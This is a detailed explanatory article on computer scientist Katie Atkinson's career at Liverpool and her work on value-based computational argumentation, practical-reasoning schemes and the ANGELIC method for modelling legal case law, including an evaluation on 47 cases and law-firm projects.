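# Katie Atkinson: career and work in computational argument and AI and law

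## Who is Katie Atkinson, and how did her career at Liverpool develop?

Katie Atkinson is a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool who studies how software can build, attack and justify arguments, especially legal arguments. She is Professor of Computer Science, Associate Pro-Vice-Chancellor (a university-wide management post) and Director of the Interdisciplinary Centre for Sustainability Research. By her own account in her university profile, she has worked on AI for more than twenty years and published over two hundred peer-reviewed articles. She currently researches explainable AI, systems that can give reasons for their answers. She took both her degrees at Liverpool and joined the staff after finishing the second.

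### Arguments, decisions and the law

Computational argumentation is the branch of AI that represents arguments and the conflicts between them, and computes which arguments to accept. Suppose two friends are deciding how to get to a wedding. One proposes driving because it is quickest. The other objects that the motorway is shut. The first checks the traffic news and finds that it reopened this morning. The objection attacks the proposal to drive, and the news of the reopening attacks the objection. Nothing attacks the news, so it is accepted and the objection is rejected. This removes the only attack on the proposal, so the proposal is accepted too. A program can work this out from a list of the arguments and a list of the attacks, without any information about weddings or roads.

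Atkinson described the method in much the same order in an interview with Artificial Lawyer (2017), a legal technology news site. Researchers first need a formal representation of arguments and how they interact. They fill it with real arguments, work out which ones attack or support each other and why, and then run algorithms that pick out the "winning" sets. She expected such models to support human decision makers rather than replace them, at least in the short term. She found the models particularly attractive because people can inspect the reasons for accepting or rejecting an argument.

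The friends are deciding what to do, which is practical reasoning. Whether the motorway is open is a question of fact that they can settle by checking a traffic report. But suppose the second friend would still prefer the train because it pollutes less. The two can agree on every fact (the car is quicker, the train is cleaner) and still disagree, because one cares more about saving time and the other about the environment, so more evidence won't help. Atkinson's doctoral thesis was about how software could argue over proposals for action, including disagreements of this kind.

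AI and law is the research field that builds computer models of legal knowledge, reasoning and decisions. It is an obvious place to use computational argumentation, because in a legal case two sides argue against each other and a judge has to decide between them and give reasons. Researchers were applying AI to legal reasoning in the 1970s. According to *hype v reality*, an article in the barristers' magazine Counsel, the field became established with the first International Conference on AI and Law, in Boston in 1987. An international association followed in 1991 and a journal in 1992. Liverpool researchers took part from the first conference onwards.

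### From student to dean

Atkinson took her bachelor's degree in 2002. Two of her lecturers, Michael Wooldridge and Simon Parsons, taught courses on AI and on multi-agent systems, in which several programs act independently and interact. In her doctoral thesis, *What Should We Do?* (Atkinson, 2005), she thanked them for "initially sparking my interest in the subject". The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funder of British science, funded her doctorate, and Peter McBurney and Trevor Bench-Capon supervised it. She submitted the thesis in September 2005. Her examiners were Paul Leng, from her own department, and Douglas Walton, a philosopher at the University of Winnipeg whose account of practical reasoning the thesis extends. Parsons and Walton later wrote papers with her.

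Atkinson's own list of papers, *Publications*, has ten items for 2005 besides her thesis, all ten co-authored with Bench-Capon.

Exact start dates for most of her posts are hard to find, so the dates here come from records that show her in each role. She joined the staff after her doctorate. Around 2007 to 2009 she organised the department's open days and applicant visits, as she recorded on an early version of the University of Liverpool's *Other Academic Activities* page. She later became outreach officer and led a team that ran computer science activities for schoolchildren, as she noted on the updated version of that page.

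She was a Reader, the British rank just below professor, when the University of Liverpool announced a partnership with the legal services business Riverview Law (*Artificial Intelligence project to support law firm*). The announcement is undated, but the press covered the partnership in January 2015. On 22 February 2016, the International Association for AI and Law introduced her as Professor and Head of the Department of Computer Science (*Katie Atkinson's podcast on NetLawMedia*). She therefore became a professor between the winter of 2014–15 and February 2016, and probably became head of department in the same period.

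She was still head that September, when the department reported on one of her papers in the University of Liverpool's *News & Events* (2016), and in March 2017, when Artificial Lawyer interviewed her. She was also head in the run-up to a 2018 legal technology forum, for which she recorded Netlaw Media's *Developments in Research on Artificial Intelligence & Law*.

Her next post was at the School of Electrical Engineering, Electronics and Computer Science, which includes the department. In March 2019 the Lord Chief Justice, the head of the judiciary in England and Wales, announced a group to advise senior judges on AI. Atkinson was a member, and the University of Liverpool's *Liverpool computer scientist to advise judiciary on AI* gave her title as Interim Dean. By 2021, when she spoke at Stanford, she was Dean, according to Stanford Law School's speaker biography, *Katie Atkinson*. The University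 of Liverpool scheduled her inaugural lecture for 30 March 2023. British universities use such lectures to mark an appointment to a chair, which Atkinson had received at least seven years earlier.

She was Dean in 2024 when she joined a European advisory board on AI in the courts (University of Liverpool, *Professor Katie Atkinson joins EC board to advise on AI in the judiciary*). She also signed as Dean when she wrote the university's obituary of Bench-Capon, between his death on 20 May 2024 and his funeral on 14 June. By spring 2025 she had her present titles. She used them in *AI and law* (Atkinson, 2025), an article for the magazine *Science in Parliament*, and in a sponsored Times Higher Education podcast on 28 April 2025, *The University of Liverpool expands sustainability research with new interdisciplinary centre*. Her titles therefore changed between June 2024 and April 2025. The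 University of Liverpool's *Our Staff*, an undated staff list, gives Boris Konev as Dean. Some online biographies of Atkinson still give the deanship as her current job.

The university founded the sustainability centre in 2024. According to the University of Liverpool's *Interdisciplinary Centre for Sustainability Research (ICSR)*, it aims to bring together researchers from different disciplines and work with outside experts on the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, starting with those on climate. Atkinson also co-leads AI for Life, a university research theme on using AI against major social problems. Although these roles are outside legal argument, her University of Liverpool profile still lists explainable AI for legal reasoning among her current projects.

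### Trevor Bench-Capon

The department already had a reputation in both of Atkinson's fields when she arrived, and it owed much of that to one of her supervisors, Trevor Bench-Capon (1953–2024). He read philosophy and economics at Oxford and stayed for a doctorate, with a thesis titled "Can God be an Object of Reference?". He then spent six years in the policy and computer branches of the Department of Health and Social Security. This gave him practical experience for his work at Imperial College London, where he applied logic programming to legislation. In this approach, the rules of a statute are written as logical statements, from which a computer can draw conclusions about particular cases.

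Liverpool appointed him as a lecturer in 1987. He became a professor in 2004 and was head of department from 2005 to 2008. As head, he oversaw the department's move from the Chadwick Tower to the Ashton Building, a refurbished listed building. He told Atkinson afterwards that he felt he now worked in a "proper" university department.

In *Obituary*, Atkinson credits Bench-Capon's research with making Liverpool an international centre for AI and law and for computational models of argument. She was writing as a colleague, but the record supports her. He had a paper at the first International Conference on AI and Law in 1987 and at every later one up to his death. He also co-founded COMMA, the international conference on computational models of argument. Liverpool hosted the first meeting in 2006 because a European research project, ASPIC, had promised to hold one. In Atkinson and Dunne (2024),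 *A tribute to Trevor Bench-Capon (1953–2024)*, Paul Dunne recalls that nobody had planned a second, but the first went well enough for COMMA to become an event held every two years.

Atkinson's work builds most directly on the value-based argumentation framework, which he presented in 2002. The framework is a way of working out which arguments are acceptable to people who rank values differently, like the friends choosing between the car and the train. Dunne remembers that not everyone in the field accepted it at first.

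Bench-Capon encouraged Atkinson to take a doctorate, and they went on writing together for about two decades. By 2006 they wanted a more formal basis for their account of values, and Atkinson proposed transition systems, which are models of how actions move the world from one state to another. She writes that he often named the resulting paper, published in 2007, as one of his favourites among their joint work. He retired in 2012 but stayed on as an honorary visiting professor. In 2013 Atkinson, Henry Prakken and Adam Wyner edited a book of essays for his sixtieth birthday. She and Bench-Capon kept collaborating after he retired, and four of the five papers on her list for 2021 are joint work.

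Her appreciation of Bench-Capon in the tribute is short and mostly about research. When they presented their early papers, audiences kept asking what a "value" was and how anyone could capture one formally. After one of these sessions, Bench-Capon told her he was sure that value-based reasoning would become mainstream in AI one day. "How right he was," she writes, pointing to AI researchers' current interest in ethics, values and explainability. He was right about the topics, but it doesn't follow that the field has adopted the methods he and Atkinson developed.

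### Other collaborators and students

Three of her other regular co-authors are Liverpool colleagues. Paul Dunne specialises in computational complexity, the study of how much computation a problem requires. He, Atkinson and her student Samer Nofal have looked for faster ways to compute which arguments stand. Three arguments about a wedding are easy to sort by hand, but thirty arguments can form more than a billion sets, so a program that tested every set would be too slow for a large debate.

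Atkinson's work with Frans Coenen is on data mining. They began with methods in which software agents cooperate to cluster data, and later extended the work to laboratory instruments and documents from law firms. Danushka Bollegala, who works on machine learning and language, joined them on several of the document projects, including a system for extracting information from commercial law documents (2017) and one for automatically paginating bundles of legal papers (2019). Bollegala also wrote a survey of explanation in AI and law with Atkinson and Bench-Capon in 2020.

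Atkinson worked with Adam Wyner on formal models of the arguments in legal cases and, from about 2011 to 2015, on online tools that let citizens criticise a government's policy proposals point by point. Henry Prakken, of Utrecht University, had helped her with her thesis. In joint papers from 2013 to 2015, he and Atkinson turned common patterns of argument from past legal cases into formal schemes.

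Atkinson's own list of doctoral students, the University of Liverpool's *Research students*, has seven completed theses.

| Student | Year | Thesis title |
|---|---|---|
| Dan Cartwright | 2010 | Digital Decision-Making: Using Computational Argumentation to Support Democratic Processes |
| Santhana Chaimontree | 2012 | Multi-Agent Data Mining with Negotiation: A Study in Multi-Agent Based Clustering |
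| Samer Nofal | 2013 | Algorithms for Argument Systems |
| Rolando Medellin-Gasque | 2013 | Argumentation-based Dialogues over Cooperative Plans |
| Martyn Lloyd-Kelly | 2014 | Modelling Emotions and Simulating their Effects on Social Interactions in Agent Systems |
| Luke Riley | 2015 | Decentralised Coalition Formation Methods for Multi-Agent Systems |
| Latifa Al-Abdulkarim | 2017 | Representation of Case Law for Argumentative Reasoning |

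Only Al-Abdulkarim's thesis is about law. The others are about software agents, data, public debate or the algorithms themselves, a wider range than readers might expect from Atkinson's reputation in legal AI.

The list is old and shows no completions after 2017, so it must be missing later graduates. It lists eight students as still at work, including Joe Collenette. From 2016 to 2019, he and Atkinson published papers on how giving simulated agents emotions and moods affects their cooperation, a theme close to Lloyd-Kelly's. By 2020 he had moved to legal reasoning and was writing with her and Bench-Capon about the European Court of Human Rights.

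Jack Mumford, another co-author on her legal work, came to Liverpool as a researcher, not as her doctoral student. He received his doctorate from King's College London in July 2022, and the college's *Past PhD students* lists his thesis on neural networks and argument.

### Chemistry and materials

Some of Atkinson's recent research is in chemistry. An EPSRC grant, "Digital navigation of chemical space for function", runs from December 2021 to May 2027, and no other grant listed on the University of Liverpool's research page, *Katie Atkinson*, extends beyond June 2026. Chemists use "chemical space" to mean all the compounds that could exist, which are far too many to make and test one by one. Her colleague Sven Schewe is also on the grant, according to the University of Liverpool's *Argumentation and Representation of Knowledge Group*.

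Atkinson says she aims to bring symbolic AI to the discovery of materials. Symbolic AI reasons with knowledge that people have written down, such as rules, instead of patterns learned from data. Her models of argument are also symbolic AI, but materials discovery is a new subject for her. She is also on the leadership team of AIchemy, a UK-wide hub for AI in chemistry funded by UK Research and Innovation, the national funding body. Other grants since 2022 have supported her work on biodiversity, music recommendation and the severity of infectious diseases.

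Atkinson's move into chemistry followed earlier work on laboratory instruments. From 2014 to 2017 she and Coenen worked with a company, CSols, on intelligent drivers, the software that connects these instruments to computers. In 2015 they and their colleagues published a paper on predicting when such instruments will fail. A second partnership with CSols ran from August 2018 to October 2021, ending two months before the chemistry grant started.

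## What did her doctoral thesis propose, and how was it developed?

In her thesis, Atkinson asked how software agents could propose actions to one another, challenge and defend the proposals, and reason about them together. A software agent is a program that acts on its own to meet the goals its designers gave it. She developed a template for proposing an action and a list of sixteen ways to challenge such a proposal. She used Bench-Capon's value-based argumentation frameworks to decide which proposals survive the challenges.

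### Why a goal does not settle an action

Philosophers in a long tradition going back to Aristotle treat practical reasoning as a kind of proof. In an example Atkinson borrows, a traveller needs to reach London by 4.15 and the 2.30 train would arrive in time, so the traveller concludes that this is the train to take. But someone can accept both premises and still sensibly reject the conclusion. There may be a better way to get to London, or catching the train may prevent the traveller from doing something preferable that afternoon. The trip may also have a side effect, such as its cost, that is bad enough to make the traveller give up the goal.

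Atkinson took her explanation of this failure from the philosopher John Searle. Someone who believes p, and believes that p implies q, is committed to believing q, but wanting something doesn't commit a person to wanting everything they believe will follow from it. A doctor who intends to cure a patient, and believes the treatment will hurt, does not have to intend the pain. Searle considered adding "all things considered" and asking for the "best" means to the goal, but was not satisfied with this repair. Nobody can consider everything, and the argument includes no definition of "best".

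Designers of agents usually avoided the problem by giving the program a fixed set of plans and a fixed way of scoring outcomes. Atkinson accepted that this works for some systems, but she objected that the designer then decides in advance much of what the agent is supposed to reason about.

### Splitting the goal into three

Douglas Walton had proposed treating these arguments as presumptions instead of proofs. He wrote them as argumentation schemes, templates for common kinds of argument whose conclusions hold unless someone challenges them successfully. Each scheme comes with critical questions, which are the standard challenges to it. In his sufficient-condition scheme for practical reasoning, agent a has goal G, and action A is enough to achieve G, so a ought to do A. He attached four critical questions:

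- Are there other ways to achieve G?
- Is it possible to do A?
- Does a have other goals to take into account?
- Does A have other consequences to take into account?

Atkinson thought that the word "goal" was used for too many different things. In her example, she is in Liverpool and a friend in London is about to leave for Australia indefinitely. To catch him she must reach London before 4.30, and the 1.30 train arrives at 4.15. She can justify taking it by saying that she wants to be in London by 4.30, that she wants to see her friend before he goes, or that friendship requires her to see him.

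All three justifications support taking the same train, but Walton's question about other ways to achieve the goal has a different answer for each. If the goal is to be in London, she could drive there. If it is to see her friend, she could skip London and say goodbye at Heathrow. If it is to honour the friendship, a telephone call and an apology might be enough.

She therefore replaced the goal with a state (the situation that the action produces), a goal (the features of it that the agent wants) and a value (the reason for wanting them). Her full scheme is:

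- in circumstances R,
- do action A,
- to reach state S,
- which realises goal G,
- which promotes value V.

With more parts to attack, Walton's four questions became sixteen. The numbers below are Atkinson's.

| Part under attack | Critical questions |
|---|---|
| Circumstances | Are they true (1)? Are they possible (12)? |
| Action | Is it possible (13)? |
| State | Will the action produce it (2)? Could another action produce it (5)? Is it possible (14)? |
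| Goal | Does the state include it (3)? Could another action achieve it (6)? Is it achievable at all (15)? |
| Value | Does the goal promote it (4)? Is there another way to promote it (7)? Does the action have a side effect that demotes it (8)? Is it a legitimate value (16)? |
| Neglect of other values | Does the action demote another value (9)? Does it promote another value (10)? Does it rule out an action that would promote another value (11)? |

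Question 10 is unusual because it challenges the reason for acting but not the action itself. Some questions have weaker and stronger versions. For example, an opponent can deny that the circumstances are as described, or can deny it and also state what they really are. The thesis defines thirty-four attacks, counting these versions.

A program needs exact conditions for each of them. In the thesis, a state assigns true or false to every proposition in the model, and a goal is a logical formula that a state may or may not satisfy. A function called *value* gives each goal a value and a sign, which is + if the goal promotes the value, – if it demotes it and = if it does neither. A proposal is sound if four things hold:

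1. R is the case.
2. Doing A in R results in S.
3. S satisfies G.
4. *value*(G) = ⟨v, +⟩.

An agent can then answer Question 9 by checking its own beliefs for a different goal H and a different value w, where S satisfies H and *value*(H) = ⟨w, –⟩.

Atkinson also sorted the attacks by what it would take to settle them. Some disputes are about what is true, which the parties can investigate. Others are about language, and the parties can avoid most of these by agreeing on terms beforehand. Questions 5 to 11 are about what is best, and two rational parties may never agree on them.

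### Deciding which arguments stand

The critical questions produce arguments and counterarguments, but they don't determine which arguments prevail. To decide this, Atkinson used the argumentation framework of the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung, which consists of a set of arguments and a relation specifying which arguments attack which others. A group of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another. A conflict-free group is admissible if it attacks every argument that attacks one of its members. A preferred extension is an admissible group that is not part of any larger admissible group, and it represents a position that someone could defend in full.

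A framework can have several preferred extensions. If it contains only two arguments and they attack each other, each forms a preferred extension by itself, and Dung's theory gives no reason to choose between them.

Bench-Capon's value-based argumentation framework (VAF) assigns a value to each argument and defines an audience as a person or group with a particular ranking of those values. An attack succeeds for an audience unless that audience prefers the attacked argument's value to the attacker's, so an attack between arguments with the same value always succeeds. Factual arguments have the value "truth", which every audience must rank highest because people cannot choose the facts.

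For a given ranking of the values, the preferred extension is unique and non-empty as long as the framework has no cycle of attacks in which every argument has the same value. In a cycle with more than one value, some argument must attack one with a higher-ranked value. That attack fails, which breaks the cycle. Once all the cycles are broken, a program can accept the arguments that nothing attacks, reject the ones they defeat, and repeat this until every argument is accepted or rejected. This is fast, whereas finding preferred extensions in Dung's original frameworks can be intractable.

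### Hal, Carla and the insulin

Atkinson tried out the method on a well-known moral dilemma about two diabetics, Hal and Carla. Hal has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will die without some. Carla has insulin at home, but Hal doesn't have permission to enter her house. The dilemma is whether he may break in and take it.

Atkinson built the debate from these arguments:

- **Hal's proposal** (value: life). Hal should break in, because the insulin will keep him alive.
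- **The property objection** (value: property). The insulin is Carla's, so Hal should stay out. This attacks Hal's proposal through question 9.
- **The danger objection** (value: life). Taking the insulin would leave Carla without any and threaten her life. This attacks Hal's proposal through question 8.
- **The factual replies** (value: truth). Carla was only assuming that she would run out, and Hal knows that she has plenty. These attack the danger objection through question 2.

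The danger objection has the same value as Hal's proposal, so by itself it would defeat the proposal for every audience. But the factual replies defeat that objection for every audience, so only the property objection can still defeat Hal's proposal.

Two audiences can agree on all the facts and still differ on whether Hal may take the insulin. If an audience ranks life above property, the property objection's attack on Hal's proposal fails, so the proposal is accepted and he may take the insulin. If the audience ranks property above life, the attack succeeds, so the proposal is not accepted and he may not.

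Oddly, in the first result, the audience that puts life first accepts both Hal's proposal and the property objection meant to defeat it, because nothing attacks the objection. The objection can be read as a good reason that has been outweighed. If Hal's proposal also attacked the objection, this audience would reject the objection, and neither audience's verdict on the proposal would change.

Atkinson then added another argument, that Hal should compensate Carla by replacing what he takes. This argument also promotes property, so it defeats the property objection however an audience ranks the values. Both audiences now accept that Hal may take the insulin and must replace it, without having to agree on which value matters more.

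### Where do the rankings come from?

Dunne mentions the early resistance to VAFs in *A tribute to Trevor Bench-Capon (1953–2024)* but doesn't say what the objections were. One serious objection was already in print when Bench-Capon presented VAFs. In *Rationality in Action* (2001), Searle complained that theories of choice treat people's preferences as given before they start to reason, when preferences are "typically the product of practical reasoning". He was criticising standard decision theory, but a VAF also needs a ranking of values before it can determine which attacks succeed.

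The objection is awkward for Atkinson, who quotes it with approval and broadly follows Searle's account. She replies that rankings can emerge during a debate, and points to a dialogue system by Doutre and colleagues in which they do. The insulin case suggests another answer, since a new argument can sometimes make the ranking irrelevant. Neither answer fully meets the objection, because when a dispute depends on the ranking, the framework can be used to work out what follows from each ranking but not to explain why anyone should hold it.

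### Two programs for people

Atkinson turned the scheme into a set of rules for conversation called PARMA (Persuasive ARgument for Multiple Agents). It has twenty-five moves for entering and leaving a dialogue, asking about a position, stating one and denying parts of one. Each player has a public record of the statements they must defend. She wrote a Java program that let two people argue under these rules and rejected illegal moves. In her sample dialogue, one player wants a beach holiday in Greece and the other wants to ski. The first objects that skiing is expensive, but agrees to it after the other replies that Eastern Europe is cheap.

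The program worked as specified, but her evaluation found three problems:

- The program couldn't see what the players believed and had to infer it from their moves.
- Natural conversation is so flexible that the rules might constrain it too little for the computer to be of much help.
- An uncooperative player could bring the discussion to a standstill.

Players also faced too many options, and had to understand the underlying theory to choose well among them.

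Her second system, PARMENIDES (Persuasive ARguMENt In DEmocracieS), gave users much less freedom. It was a website that presented a government's case for a policy, here the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one screen at a time. Users could reject the values behind the case, deny that invasion would promote them or have the promised effects, name harmful side effects, suggest other actions, or dispute the description of Iraq. These responses correspond to six of the sixteen critical questions. Users could then build their own case.

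The site stored visitors' answers so that a government could see which parts of its case they rejected. It could, for example, distinguish visitors who thought that Saddam Hussein had no weapons of mass destruction from those who thought he would disarm without a war. A human moderator still had to read anything that visitors typed in their own words. Atkinson judged from the site's design that the public could use it, but she did not report a trial with users.

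She also worked through the Iraq debate on paper with seven software agents, including George, Tony and Jacques. The agent Robin denied that the weapons existed, which is a dispute about fact. Michael argued that an invasion would cost lives, and the war's supporters answered that world security mattered more, which is a dispute about values. Two other examples covered medical treatment and the property case *Pierson v Post*.

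Her scheme and questions could express every argument she identified in the three examples. This is good evidence that the scheme is expressive, but weaker evidence that agents could argue this way unaided, because she chose the debates and supplied the agents' beliefs and values herself. She acknowledged that the method might not scale to large, complicated decisions without extra rules to guide the search. She also found values hard to standardise. For example, good health may be the value that justifies curing a patient, but in a wider discussion it may be a goal that promotes long life.

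### What is a value, formally?

The thesis partly answered the question that conference audiences kept asking, through its function that gives each goal a value and a sign. But it did not derive the arguments from a general model of how actions change the world. In *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action* (2007), Atkinson and Bench-Capon admitted that their way of generating arguments and critical questions had been "rather ad hoc". They set out to base it on an existing model by Michael Wooldridge and Wiebe van der Hoek.

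An action-based alternating transition system (AATS) represents the situations that a group of agents can get into as states, each with a list of the propositions true in it. The agents move from one state to another by joint actions, which consist of one action from each agent. The transition function τ maps a state q and a joint action j to τ(q, j), the state that follows when the agents perform j in q.

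Atkinson and Bench-Capon added to this map a set of values for each agent and a function δ that labels the transitions. For any two states and any value, δ gives + if moving from the first state to the second promotes the value, – if it demotes it and = if it makes no difference. If the traveller from Liverpool reaches her friend in time, the transition has a + for friendship and might also have a – for thrift.

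In an AATS, values are attached to changes from one state to another, rather than to goals as in the thesis. Each change can promote a value, demote it or leave it unaffected. This defines a value's role in the reasoning precisely enough for a program to use, but somebody still has to choose the agent's values and decide how each change affects them.

The scheme and its questions can now be stated in terms of the map. To make a proposal is to identify a joint action that leads from the present state to one where the goal becomes true, by a transition marked + for the chosen value. Asking question 4 means denying that +, and asking question 9 means pointing to a – for some other value on the same transition.

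Atkinson and Bench-Capon also divided practical reasoning into three stages. The agents first agree on what is relevant, and so on the map of possible states. They then work out which state they are in, and finally choose an action. In the paper's example, one agent recognises three relevant propositions and has a map of eight states, while the other recognises only two and has a map of four. They have to resolve this difference before they can usefully compare how they rank their values.

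### When the outcome depends on someone else

Joint actions revealed a problem that the sixteen questions had missed. The traveller can't choose the outcome by herself, because it also depends on what her friend does. If she catches her train and he waits, they meet, but if he leaves early for the airport, she has spent the money and missed him.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon therefore added a seventeenth critical question: is the other agent guaranteed to do its part? It applies whenever two joint actions include the same action by the proposer but lead to different states. They placed it in the second stage, with the question of whether the circumstances are true, because it concerns something the agent is uncertain about. The question identifies the risk that the other agent will not do its part, but the paper has no rule for deciding when that risk is worth taking.

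They returned to the subject about a decade later. Atkinson lists two joint conference papers from 2016, *Value based reasoning and the actions of others* and *Argument schemes for reasoning about the actions of others*. *Taking account of the actions of others in value-based reasoning* appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2018.

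## How did she apply the theory to legal cases, and how well did it work?

Atkinson first applied her theory to law in her thesis, where she reconstructed a famous dispute over a dead fox. With Bench-Capon and her student Latifa Al-Abdulkarim, she later developed a general method for turning a body of case law into a program. The programs usually produce the same outcomes as the courts did in past cases, but people have to write the legal model and describe each case by hand.

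### The hunted fox

In *Pierson v Post* (1805), Lodowick Post was hunting a fox with hounds on waste land when Pierson, who could see the chase, killed the fox and carried it off. Post sued and won, and Pierson appealed to the Supreme Court of New York. Judge Tompkins gave the court's decision for Pierson, holding that chasing a wild animal doesn't make someone its owner and that treating it as ownership would cause endless quarrels. Judge Livingston dissented, arguing that foxes harm farmers, so the law should encourage hunters by protecting their claim to an animal they are about to catch.

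Atkinson represented each judge as a software agent with its own beliefs and values. She added two agents to represent later views of hunting, one named after the novelist Anthony Trollope, whose hunters preserve foxes for sport, and the other after Tony Banks, a British MP who opposed hunting as cruel.

The agents use her scheme for proposing actions, and they argue at three levels. They argue first about facts about the world, such as whether hunting reduces the number of foxes, then about the legal concept of ownership, and finally about the decision. Conclusions from one level become premises at the next.

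| Agent | Should the law encourage hunting? | Did Post own the fox? | Who should win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Livingston | Yes, it protects farmers | Yes | Post |
| Tompkins | Public benefit is not the law's concern | No, he never possessed it | Pierson |
| Trollope | No, hunters preserve foxes | No | Post, because Pierson acted maliciously |
| Banks | No, it is cruel | No | Pierson |

The levels help explain why the two judges seem not to address each other's arguments. Livingston's argument depends on facts about foxes and farmers, which Tompkins can ignore by starting from ownership.

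Atkinson matched every part of Tompkins's opinion to something in her model, although she already knew the opinion when she chose the agents' beliefs. Building a new set of agents for every dispute would also be slow, so a useful legal system needs one model that covers many cases.

### From factors to a program

Researchers in AI and law already used factors to describe many cases in the same terms. A factor is a legally relevant pattern of facts that favours one side. In an American trade secrets case, for example, one factor favours the plaintiff if they took security measures, and another favours the defendant if people could work out the secret by examining the product. CATO, a program for teaching law students, uses twenty-six such factors and groups them under more abstract ones, such as whether the plaintiff tried to keep the information secret.

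In *A methodology for designing systems to reason with legal cases*, Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2016) turned this hierarchy into an abstract dialectical framework (ADF), a kind of model that Brewka and Woltran had introduced. An ADF has a set of statements S, a set of links L between them, and an acceptance condition C_s for each statement s. C_s is a function that takes the set of accepted statements among the children of s (the statements s depends on) and returns true or false. Children can support their parent as well as attack it, and each statement has its own rule, whereas in Dung's argumentation frameworks every link is an attack and every argument follows the same rule.

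The Liverpool method for building these models is called ANGELIC. It has five steps:

1. Analysts identify the factors from judgments, legislation, guidance or conversations with lawyers.
2. They arrange the factors in a tree. The question for the court is at the top, with the issues below it, then the abstract factors, and the base-level factors at the bottom.
3. For each statement above the bottom level, they write an ordered list of tests for accepting or rejecting it, with a default in case no test applies.
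4. They rewrite each test as a clause in Prolog, a logic programming language.
5. They run the program on decided cases, read the judgments where it disagrees with the court, and revise the model or the description of the case.

The trade secrets tree has eighteen statements with acceptance conditions. One is that the defendant used "questionable means" to get the information. Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues gave it these tests, which the program tries in order until one applies:

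1. Reject if the defendant reverse-engineered the information.
2. Reject if the defendant developed it independently.
3. Accept if the defendant used invasive techniques.
4. Accept if the defendant used deception.
5. Accept if the defendant used restricted materials.
6. Accept if the defendant bribed an employee.
7. Reject if the plaintiff disclosed the information in negotiations.
8. Otherwise, reject.

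In *Boeing v Sierracin* (1987), for example, the program receives the case as a list of seven factors. The two that matter here are that Sierracin used restricted materials and that Boeing disclosed information in negotiations. The first four tests don't apply, but the fifth does, so the program accepts that Sierracin used questionable means. It never reaches the seventh test, which would have favoured Sierracin.

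The program then moves up the tree. Questionable means count as improper means unless the defendant could have obtained the information legitimately, and the program finds that Sierracin could not. Improper means are enough to establish misappropriation. On another branch, Boeing's security measures establish that it tried to keep the information secret, and the program accepts by default that the information was valuable, so it concludes that the information was a trade secret. Nothing suggests that Sierracin owned the information, so the program finds for Boeing, as the court did.

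The program explains its result by printing a line for each statement it decides. The words "accepted that" mark a default. For example, none of Boeing's seven factors settles whether Sierracin used the information, so the program prints "accepted that the information was used". Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues chose this default because they believed that the parties often didn't dispute the point, in which case the judgment might not discuss it. The printout is easy to check, but it leaves out the loser's arguments and cites no precedents, both of which a judge would normally include.

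The tree doesn't explicitly represent values, which were central to Atkinson's thesis. Values can explain why one test comes before another, and Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues suggested recording them in the design notes. A lawyer using the program therefore can't change the ranking of values to see how another audience would decide, as they could in a value-based argumentation framework.

### The test on 47 cases

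Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues tried the method on three areas of American and English case law that researchers had often studied.

| Area of law | Cases | Correct at first | Correct after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | 32 | 25 (78%) | 31 (97%) |
| Wild animals | 5 | 5 (100%) | 5 (100%) |
| Automobile exception | 10 | 9 (90%) | 9 (90%) |

The program initially got seven trade secrets cases wrong, all of which the plaintiff had won. In five of them, people could have reverse-engineered the product, and the model treated this as enough to defeat the plaintiff's claim, but the judgments showed that it was not. Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues proposed exceptions for unique products and for defendants who used restricted materials, which would raise the score to 29. They reached 31 by also changing the factors assigned to two of the cases, again after reading the judgments.

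The 97% therefore measures how well they could fit the model to cases whose outcomes they knew. The first score, 78%, is a better guide to how the model would do on new cases. It almost matches the 77.8% that other researchers had reported for CATO on a larger set, and is well below the 91.4% for IBP, a prediction program based on CATO. Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues warned that a practical system would need a reasonably large set of test cases to guard against over-fitting, or adjusting a model so closely to known examples that it does worse on new ones. Atkinson's slides, *How research in AI and Law is automating legal work*, list only the final scores.

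The other two results are weaker evidence than they look. The wild animals model started from Bench-Capon's earlier analysis of the same five cases, which include *Pierson v Post* and *Popov v Hayashi*. In *Popov*, two baseball fans claimed the same valuable ball, and the judge ordered them to sell it and divide the money. The program can only produce a decision for one side, so it can't have reproduced that order.

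The automobile exception lets American police search a vehicle without a warrant in some circumstances. Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues wrote their model of the exception from scratch, using ten judgments, and then tested it on the same ten. It got only *California v Acevedo* (1991) wrong. In that case the Supreme Court abandoned its earlier rule on searching closed containers in cars, but the model applied the old rule. No model of settled law could have predicted the change, and this one could not represent the date on which a rule stopped applying.

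### Work with law firms

The law firm Weightmans gave the group a chance to try ANGELIC on a problem the researchers had not chosen. Weightmans defends employers and their insurers against claims that noise at work damaged someone's hearing. It receives about 5,000 of these claims a year, and the claimant can't establish liability in more than half of them. The firm wanted a program that would find arguments for challenging weak claims and help it settle valid ones promptly.

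*Noise Induced Hearing Loss* describes how Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and colleagues built the program with three co-authors from Weightmans. The firm supplied experts, a 35-page guide, an 18-question checklist and some anonymised cases. The researchers wrote the first tree from the guide, then used the checklist and the cases to look for gaps. The experts reviewed the tree until both sides were satisfied, and claims handlers helped design the screens. The final tree had 37 statements, including one that the employer had breached its duty. The program accepts that statement if, for example, the employer did not assess the risks or took no measures to reduce noise.

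The experts corrected some details but none of the main issues, which is good evidence that the method can capture what specialists know. The longer journal version, *Noise induced hearing loss*, describes the work as a feasibility study and the programs as prototypes. Nobody had yet put the system into use, so the team could not assess its practical value.

Later statements are more positive but less precise. The University of Liverpool's *Developing AI for the legal sector* reports "very high levels of accuracy" in matching the outcomes of past deafness cases and mentions tests in three fields of law. In *Science in Parliament* (2025), Atkinson described the pilots as successful. These are the partners' own descriptions, and they are hard to assess without the number of cases and the error rate.

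The same caution applies to the other firms. When its partnership began, Riverview Law hoped AI would help its staff and customers make "quicker and better decisions", according to Legal Futures' *Artificial intelligence in the law moves step closer*. Innovate UK, a public funding agency, partly funded the projects with Riverview and Fletchers.

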